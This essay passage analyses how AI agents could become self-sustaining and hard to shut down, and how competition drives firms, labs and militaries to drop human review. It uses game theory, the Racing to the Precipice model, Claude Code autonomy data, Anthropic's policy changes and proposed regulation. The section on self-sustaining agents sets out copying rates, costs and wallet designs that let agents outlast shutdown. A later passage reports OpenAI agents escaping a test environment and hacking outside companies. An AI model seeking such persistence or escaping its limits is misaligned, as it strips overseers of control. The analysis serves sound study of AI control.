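EtherWorld records no reply from Wen. The nearest thing to one is Automaton's design, which gives each agent a short "constitution" that puts never harming a human above the agent's survival, and gives the agent's creator the right to audit every change. Audit rights shorten the feedback distance only if somebody reads the logs and can act on them. The constitution is a weaker safeguard still, because Wen has published the code under a licence that lets anyone change it, so anyone can delete the constitution before launch. Buterin has the stronger argument, at least until someone shows an agent that has run unattended for a long time without drifting.

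### When could an agent keep itself going?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the most careful account of what such projects would need in order to succeed. A *self-sustaining agent* earns money and pays for its own computing without a human sponsor. The paper's term is "self-sovereign agent", and its definition requires four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent does its tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
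- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money and computing power to keep running.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods when conditions change.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so the paper arranges them in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
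|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with software tools, at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2 | Earn at least as much as it spends | The host shuts down its machine, however rich the agent is |
| 3 | Start working copies of itself on other machines | Someone shuts copies down faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also revise its own code and tactics to keep working | The same, but each countermeasure may stop working as the agent adapts |

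Truth Terminal belongs at level 1. Spore.fun's agents covered their own costs for a time and copied themselves, but they ran on one company's servers and one team held a kill switch, so they are closer to level 2 than level 3. Automaton's code includes functions for all four levels, but that doesn't show that any automaton has reached them.

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period must at least cover its costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* divides these into running the model, paying for tools, renting servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops at $4 each. It attempts ten a day and customers accept four, so it earns $16. It spends $9 on the model, $2 on tools, $3 on a server, 50 cents on fees and $3.50 on retries, or $18 in all. It loses $2 a day, so $60 in savings will last it a month. If customers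 accepted five, it would earn $20 and gain $2 a day.

An agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt. If it has $36 saved and its only marketplace suspends it for two days, it runs out of money.

Level 3 requires new copies to start at a higher rate than people shut old ones down. Copying costs money, so the rate of new copies depends on how much an agent gains. If it costs $40 to set up a new copy, an agent that gains $2 a day can afford one every 20 days. The number of copies then tends to grow if each lasts 30 days on average before someone shuts it down, and to shrink if each lasts only 15.

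Luck matters a great deal at the start. Suppose each copy makes new copies at random, once every 20 days on average, and faces random shutdown at an average rate of once every 30 days. The chance that a line starting with one copy eventually dies out is the shutdown rate divided by the copying rate, or two in three. For a line starting with ten copies, the chance is two-thirds to the tenth power, which is less than 2%. Early shutdowns therefore do much more to end a line than late ones. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If all ten run on servers rented from the same cloud company, a single decision by that company could shut them all down.

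The developer's control also depends on who holds the money. The developer can share a single wallet with all the copies, take a cut of each copy's surplus, or let every copy keep what it earns. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they make the developer money. A shared wallet also lets the developer cut off the agents' funding by withdrawing the money. Someone who frees an AI on principle has good reason to choose the third arrangement, under which the developer can't cut off funding this way.

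### Can an agent earn a living yet?

In April 2026 the paper's answer was mostly no, based mainly on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent had scored 2.5%.

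That figure is now badly out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, and two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

A high score does not guarantee a profit. The median project in the index pays $200 and takes a human about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. If every project paid $200, and clients paid only for work that met the standard, an agent scoring 15.8% would earn about $32 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and an agent that spent all of it would lose about $118 per attempt. An agent scoring 41.3% would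 earn about $83 per attempt, so it would make a profit only if it spent less than that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens, or pieces of words, that the model writes. At that price, $83 would buy about two million tokens if the agent paid for nothing else.

The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Each project comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the agent doesn't have to find a client, win the job or deal with a complaint. The $200 price comes from a market of human workers, and it would surely fall if thousands of agents offered the same service. Models do less well on tests closer to ordinary employment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular staff tasks at the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored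 65% on average. A follow-up that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

But an agent can support itself without being a good employee. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that it only has to find one narrow kind of work that pays more than it costs to do. The paper cites a developer who reported that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That figure is revenue before costs, but it suggests that agents might not need much skill to support themselves. By late 2026, lack of skill is probably no longer the main obstacle, at least for the strongest models.

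Other obstacles have shrunk less. Small mistakes still build up over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own code can break what used to work. Earlier agents relied almost entirely on meme coins for income, which dries up when fashions change. An honest agent would also struggle to prove its honesty. Xiong and colleagues found that about nine in ten reviewers of agents on Base behaved like coordinated fake accounts.

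The agents best able to earn money are also easy to cut off. The scores of 15.8% and 41.3% both come from models whose weights Anthropic keeps on its own servers, and an agent that rents such a model stops when Anthropic closes its account. Someone who uses an open-weight model instead avoids that dependence, but the agent can earn only as much as that model's abilities allow.

### One person is enough

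Ayrey needed nobody's permission to start Truth Terminal. Wen had a company behind him, but now that he has published Automaton's code, others can do the same without one. At least one other programmer has already posted a copy. Competition played little part in any of these cases. No competitor forced Ayrey to look after a chatbot's wishes, and an agreement among the leading laboratories would not have covered him.

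None of the three projects has produced an agent that nobody could stop. So far, the only things their makers cannot take back are published code and any money whose only key is inside a sealed processor. A running agent becomes hard to recall when it earns enough to cover its costs and has copies on several hosts that do not act together. Its maker might not notice when this happens. The agent that loses $2 a day writing product descriptions would start making money if the price of running its model fell by a third, without any further human decision. A release that looks harmless because the agent will soon run out of money may therefore last.

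Persuading or threatening someone who wants to free an AI can prevent the release. But once the agent holds its own keys and has spread to other machines, its maker may be no more able to stop it than anyone else, even after a change of mind. The remaining option is to cut off the hosting, payments and accounts the agent depends on, which requires the cooperation of the companies that provide them.

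## How does competition lead firms and armed forces to hand over decisions they would rather keep?

Unlike people who free an AI on principle, competitors hand over control because they have a rival. A game with two invented firms shows how a rival can be enough to cause this. Both firms use AI to sell the same service, and each either pays a person to review the AI's decisions or lets the AI act alone. Review is slow and expensive, but it catches mistakes. The table shows each firm's overall score, with firm A's first.

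| | B keeps review | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A hands over | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose firms A and B each choose whether to keep their human reviewers or hand their decisions over to AI. If B keeps its reviewers, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 8 by handing over. If B hands over, A gets 1 by keeping its reviewers and 3 by handing over. A gains 2 by handing over whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both hand over. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains 2 from its own choice but loses 5 from its rival's, so both end up with 3, although they would prefer the 6 they would get if both kept their reviewers.

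Both firms can end up handing over decisions even if neither is reckless or wrong about the risks. Reassurance alone would not prevent this. Even if A knew that B would keep its reviewers, A would still do better by handing over its decisions, scoring 8 instead of 6. The firms would need an arrangement that binds them both, which a penalty or a treaty might provide by changing the scores.

Some competitors would keep review if they knew their rivals would too. The trading firm described at the start, for example, would have brought its dealers back once it knew that its rivals had. For a firm like that, handing over alone might score only 5, less than the 6 it gets when both firms keep review. Whether it keeps its reviewers then depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. If p is the probability that the rival keeps review, the firm can expect 6p + 1(1 − p) from keeping its own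 and 5p + 3(1 − p) from handing over. Keeping review is better only if p is above two-thirds, so a firm that wants to keep its reviewers will still let them go if it is only 60% confident that its rival will keep review.

### Racing to the precipice

The firms in the game make a yes-or-no choice, whereas the competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how careful to be. The paper models safety precautions in a race to build the first very powerful AI, but its competitors face much the same pressure as the firms.

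In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

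If no team knows how able any team is, including itself, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/*µ*. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution.

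More teams make this race more dangerous because each is less likely to bear the risk its own carelessness creates. With two teams, a team that cuts corners has an even chance of winning and bearing the extra risk it created. With five, that chance falls to one in five, but cutting corners still improves the team's odds of winning by the same amount.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about one another's ability. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster at maximum enmity and *µ* = 2, which means the gap between the most and least able teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

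| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When all the teams can see one another, a leader with a close second has to cut its safety to stay ahead. Its level of safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead is dangerous however able the leader is.

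More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the probability of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

In the model, the dangerous information is about how good each competitor's AI is. An inspector could confirm that a rival still took its precautions without adding to that danger, as long as the inspector did not reveal the rival's ability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams, and they warn that secrecy about ability can make trust harder to build.

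The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one prize and one winner and teams choose their level of safety only once. Companies that sell chatbots share a market and can correct their choices. The model also omits the ordinary savings from skipping precautions, so every team is perfectly careful at *e* = 0. Few businesses are that careful, even when they have no competitors.

### Markets

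Financial firms had already given software control of large sums by 2012. On 1 August that year, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers, and a disused function on that server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Sotala puts the loss at $440 million, and a rival took the company over within a year.

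After Knight's accident, other trading firms did not go back to human dealers. An accident like that ruins one company but leaves the rest under the same pressure to automate, since nobody can approve orders by hand as fast as software sends them. Sotala thinks the risk of such losses restrains large, established companies but also gives start-ups, which have less to lose, an opening to compete by automating more.

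Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best figures on how people hand over control in everyday work. The company analysed whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other businesses built on its models. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data and staff could not read the conversations.

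Users of Claude Code approve each action by hand unless they change the settings. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the time from when Claude starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for beginners. They were still supervising, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step.

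Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so growing trust and more ambitious projects probably explain part of the increase. Between August and December, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

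In the sample of single actions, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic could not see what its customers did after the model answered, so a human may have later checked the work of some agents that seemed unsupervised. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where mistakes are usually easy to undo, and the pattern may differ in hospitals or banks.

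The study does not show that users gave Claude more freedom because a rival had done so. Many were probably tired of approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People evidently still exercise judgement when the question seems worth their time. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default instead of manual approval.

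### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI also hand much of their work to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. By September, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They still fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently, and OpenAI describes humans as central to the work.

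Measuring the change by the amount of code exaggerates it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Also, if Claude writes all of a company's code but people choose the experiments, people still make most of the important decisions, so the 26% figure matters more than the 80% one.

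Anthropic published its figures along with a request for a way to pause AI development worldwide that everyone could verify, and it went on automating its research. A company that automated reluctantly, because of competition, would behave this way, since it would want any pause to bind its rivals too. So would a company that wanted to automate anyway and look responsible, because making the request requires little of it.

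### The pause that Anthropic would not make alone

Anthropic had earlier tried to hold back on its own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, it promised to pause training and release if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It hoped that other companies would follow, and Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Competition can therefore also raise standards, at least where raising them requires little sacrifice. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026.

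Dropping a promise removes a point at which people had agreed to stop and check, much as dismissing the reviewers does for the two firms in the game. It does not in itself hand any decision to an AI.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. The risk to society depends on every developer. The company argues that if the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

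Other reasons for the change had less to do with rivals. Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Some of the protections that the old policy seemed to require might also be impossible for one company to put in place. RAND, a research institute, considers it impossible at present to keep model weights safe from the most capable states. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules also rewarded wishful thinking, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have meant very burdensome measures or a pause.

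Some of the new policy's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay the model as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own models until it does. This is almost the counterfactual test written as company policy, because Anthropic promises to hold back if its rivals verifiably do. But Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

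How much changed is disputed. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, point out that earlier versions also contained an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

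The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but considers it a broken promise that will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never believed in the policy, asks only that people learn from having been wrong about it. By contrast, the researcher davidad argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement is no longer plausible.

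The critics are right about trust. In the game where confidence above two-thirds keeps both firms honest, every broken promise lowers that confidence, and firms that would have kept their reviewers let them go. It is harder to say whether competition really forced the decision. Anthropic was arguably in the lead at the time, as thezvi remarks, and a leader has less reason to fear falling behind. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes a leader careless, and a lead in AI can disappear within months. The role of competition will be clearer if Anthropic has a long and obvious lead and has to choose whether to delay.

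### Many small handovers

In each case so far, one organization gives up one kind of decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if nearly every organization does the same. People have influence over companies and governments partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, these institutions have less reason to serve people, who can no longer withhold anything the institutions need. Competition makes this hard to resist, because a country that keeps expensive human officials and workers falls behind one that replaces them. Humans could lose control this way without any AI rebelling or anyone deciding that they should.

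One good objection is that many people already have power without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, but in most democracies they have a lot of political influence because they vote and own property. If people still had votes and owned shares in the companies that use AI, they could keep their influence in the same way, perhaps with AI advisers to warn them when it was slipping.

But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who staff the courts and police that protect pensions. Pensioners' rights might be less secure if AI did those jobs too. Oil-rich states can often do without their people's taxes, and many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore seem right that people could lose their influence gradually, but this is less likely where rights are strong before the handover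 begins.

### From approving a strike to interrupting one

Military planners distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must give the order before a weapon attacks, and a human "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can interrupt it. Sotala cites a 2012 study by Wallach and Allen, who found that the US military eventually wanted to move its robotic weapons from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. Experienced users of Claude Code have made the same move, with much less at stake.

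In the same year, Human Rights Watch described defensive weapons that shoot down incoming rockets and already gave the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a target and the rocket lands in 12, the right to override is of little use. People can also lose control of the decision to fire while still pulling the trigger. Sotala gives the example of a robot that points out hidden snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust it completely, they are in effect carrying out its orders, so giving the robot its own gun would barely change who decides.

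*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but reviewing that many targets carefully in a day would have required many people.

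One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

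Each explanation would need a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, a human planner with the same files could have made the same mistake, and more human review would have helped only if reviewers had time to check the files against newer evidence. If officers ignored warnings, people took part in the decision and the failure was theirs. Only the third explanation, that officers relied too heavily on the AI, would make Minab a case of handing over control in practice. Until the Pentagon publishes what it knows, Minab is weak evidence for any of the three.

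### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Just before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. That is a serious point, since few voters would want a private company to have a veto over national defence.

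On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

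When one supplier refuses, a customer with alternatives can go elsewhere, so refusing may lose the supplier a lot of business and change little about the weapons. The supplier would then be in the position of A, the firm that keeps review in the two-firm game. But if the limits in OpenAI's agreement hold, OpenAI did not take the business from its rival Anthropic simply by dropping them.

The dispute also suggests that competition does not dictate everything. Three days after Anthropic explained that it could not commit to pausing alone, it accepted a heavy loss rather than give up two limits. The blogger thezvi, who strongly criticizes the dropped promise, gives the company credit for this. He has more hope in a laboratory that takes a stand today than in one that promises to do so later.

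### Why military pressure is harder to relieve

A company that keeps its reviewers when its rival does not will lose customers, but usually over months, so it can change course when it notices. An army that waits for human approval when its enemy does not may lose its aircraft on the first morning of a war. The army therefore needs to be surer that its rival will also keep review, even if its generals prefer human control as strongly as before. The cautious competitor in the earlier example, who would keep review if its rival did, needed to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival when the worst outcome scored 1. If the worst outcome is a lost war and scores −10, it needs to be about 93% sure.

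Secrecy makes that confidence very hard to get. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a line of software, which a technician could change the day after an inspection. Armies also have good reasons to hide how their weapons choose targets, because an enemy that knew could evade or deceive those weapons. Companies keep secrets too, but their customers, former employees and financial filings reveal a lot about how they work.

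Sometimes an agreement to keep humans in control would not address the problem. An operator of a missile-defence system has seconds to decide because missiles are fast, whether a person or a computer launched them. Even if an enemy verifiably kept humans in charge of its launches, the operator would have no more time.

### What would have happened without a rival?

Competition can be an excuse for handovers that would have happened anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain most automation without it, because employers replace people when machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate. If the firms in the game each scored 7 instead of 3 when both handed over, there would be no trap. Both would hand over gladly and would oppose any agreement that stopped them.

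Tedium, rather than competition, seems to explain most of what Anthropic's customers did. A programmer who works alone on a hobby has no competitor, but still finds it tedious to approve the two-hundredth harmless command. Even without rivals, AI laboratories would have automated routine coding, because the models became good at it. Their spending is harder to explain as a way to save money. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. Over 250 working days that would come to $5.75 million, far more than most researchers earn. At that price a laboratory is paying for speed, which is worth most to a company that fears coming second. A monopolist in a hurry to cure a disease might also pay for speed, so the spending suggests competitive pressure but doesn't prove it.

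Knight Capital would probably have used trading software anyway, because software was already cheaper than dealers. Competition better explains why it had new code running on the morning the exchange's programme opened, since a firm with no rivals could have waited a week and checked the eighth server.

Armed forces also have reasons to automate that don't depend on rivals. In 2000 the US Congress told the US armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite a US Air Force report in which the largest expected savings came from needing fewer people. And a commander who can hit a launcher before it moves will want to do so even if the enemy has no AI. Only the last step, from a machine that proposes targets to one that attacks without waiting for human approval, depends on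 rivals. Amodei objected that the models were not reliable enough for that step, and an army that agreed would have little reason to take it except the fear that an enemy would take it first.

Of these cases, the dropped commitment to pause is the hardest to imagine without rivals. A company with no competitors would have lost revenue during a pause, but it would not have fallen behind. It would still have found the tests ambiguous and the security requirements daunting, and it might have weakened them, but it could not have argued that pausing would leave the field to someone worse.

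Competition seems to determine how early firms and armed forces hand over decisions to AI, and how much risk they accept in doing so, more often than whether they hand them over at all. For example, a firm that cut six months of testing to launch first might restore them if its rivals verifiably did the same. But if it automated a job because the AI did it better, it will not rehire people even if its rivals do.

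## How far can agreements and laws slow a race to hand over control?

In the game with two firms, each gains 2 by handing its decisions to AI, whatever the other does. Both therefore hand over, and each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if neither did. A government can change this by fining any firm that hands over. If the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the firm) is more than 2, the firm does better by keeping control.

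Suppose the fine is 10 and inspectors catch half of the firms that hand over. The expected penalty is 5, and the scores become:

| | B keeps review | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 1, 3 |
| A hands over | 3, 1 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 3 by handing over control. If B hands over control, A gets 1 by keeping its reviewers and −2 by handing over. Both firms therefore keep their reviewers, and neither pays the fine.

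If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the same fine of 10 carries an expected penalty of 1, so a firm that hands over control alone still scores 7 and is not deterred. A fine of 10 works only if the detection rate is above 20%. At a 10% detection rate, the fine would have to be above 20. Governments can't raise fines indefinitely, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Even a fine large enough to bankrupt a firm does little to deter one that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race.

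Detection also depends on exactly what the law requires. Inspectors can easily check whether a person signed each decision, but checking whether that person thought about it is much harder. If one employee signs 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets less than six seconds, which is too little time for a real review even though every decision has a signature.

### When a verified promise is enough

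Even a mediocre inspection can persuade some firms to keep review without a fine. The more cautious firm described earlier scores 5 by handing over alone and 6 when both firms keep review, so it will keep review if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and an inspector who catches half of all handovers visits the rival and finds nothing wrong. Out of 100 rivals, 60 would be keeping review, and the inspector would miss 20 of the 40 that were not. A clean report therefore raises the firm's confidence to 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is enough for it to keep its reviewers.

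The army that could lose a war needs to be about 93% sure that its rival is complying. If it also starts out 60% sure, it needs an inspector who catches almost nine in ten cheats.

Verification can restrain even a firm that would score 8 by cheating, as long as the two firms face each other year after year. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheating firm gains 2 a year until its rival notices and hands over control too, then loses 3 a year. If the rival notices quickly, the firm loses more than it gains. Treaties between great powers depend on this kind of retaliation, since no court can make a great power pay a fine.

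### Laboratories that ask to be held back

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

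The signatories blamed competitive pressure, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. But the same article describes a laboratory that stopped alone. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and its head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training. So a laboratory alarmed by an incident can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. The letter was about a longer slowdown that starts before anything has gone wrong, when rivals may not be alarmed.

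In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any other promise. In the game, they raise the chance of catching a firm that hands over control, and their clean reports reassure a firm's rivals. But until a law protects AI evaluators from being sent away, as bank supervisors are protected, a company could end their access just when they find something.

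On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord sets no fine, the expected penalty for cheating is zero however good the audits are. It could still help cautious firms if outsiders see the audit results, but it does not deter firms that gain by cheating.

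In November, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period bears most directly on handing over control, because it delays the point at which an AI starts directing the research that produces its successor. A company that waited alone would give its rivals two or three months to gain on it, but if every company had to wait, each would roughly keep its place in the race. The rule therefore suits companies under competitive pressure, but it only delays the handover, because a company could let the new model run its whole research programme once the wait ended.

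### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Under US antitrust law, an agreement between rivals to produce less is a classic offence, because customers end up paying more for less. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might rule out the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).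 The plaintiffs say that a slower race makes their subscriptions worth less.

The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself, and they are asking the companies to rely on that. In the game, though, a firm that keeps review while its rival hands over control gets the worst score, 1.

A good motive may not protect the companies. An engineers' professional society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Plaintiffs also have to prove that there was an agreement, however. Courts do not accept similar behaviour alone as proof of a conspiracy, so it would not be enough to show that four executives praised the same idea in public on the same day.

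Companies take much less legal risk when they ask the government to slow everyone down than when they agree among themselves to slow down. The plaintiffs accept this, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies that observed it would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with one another. Amodei has asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least make them possible. Laboratories could probably share test methods with only guidance from regulators. A joint limit on speed looks much more like the classic antitrust offence, so it would be safest as a law.

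### What the state laws require

Congress has passed no such law, but three states have acted. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

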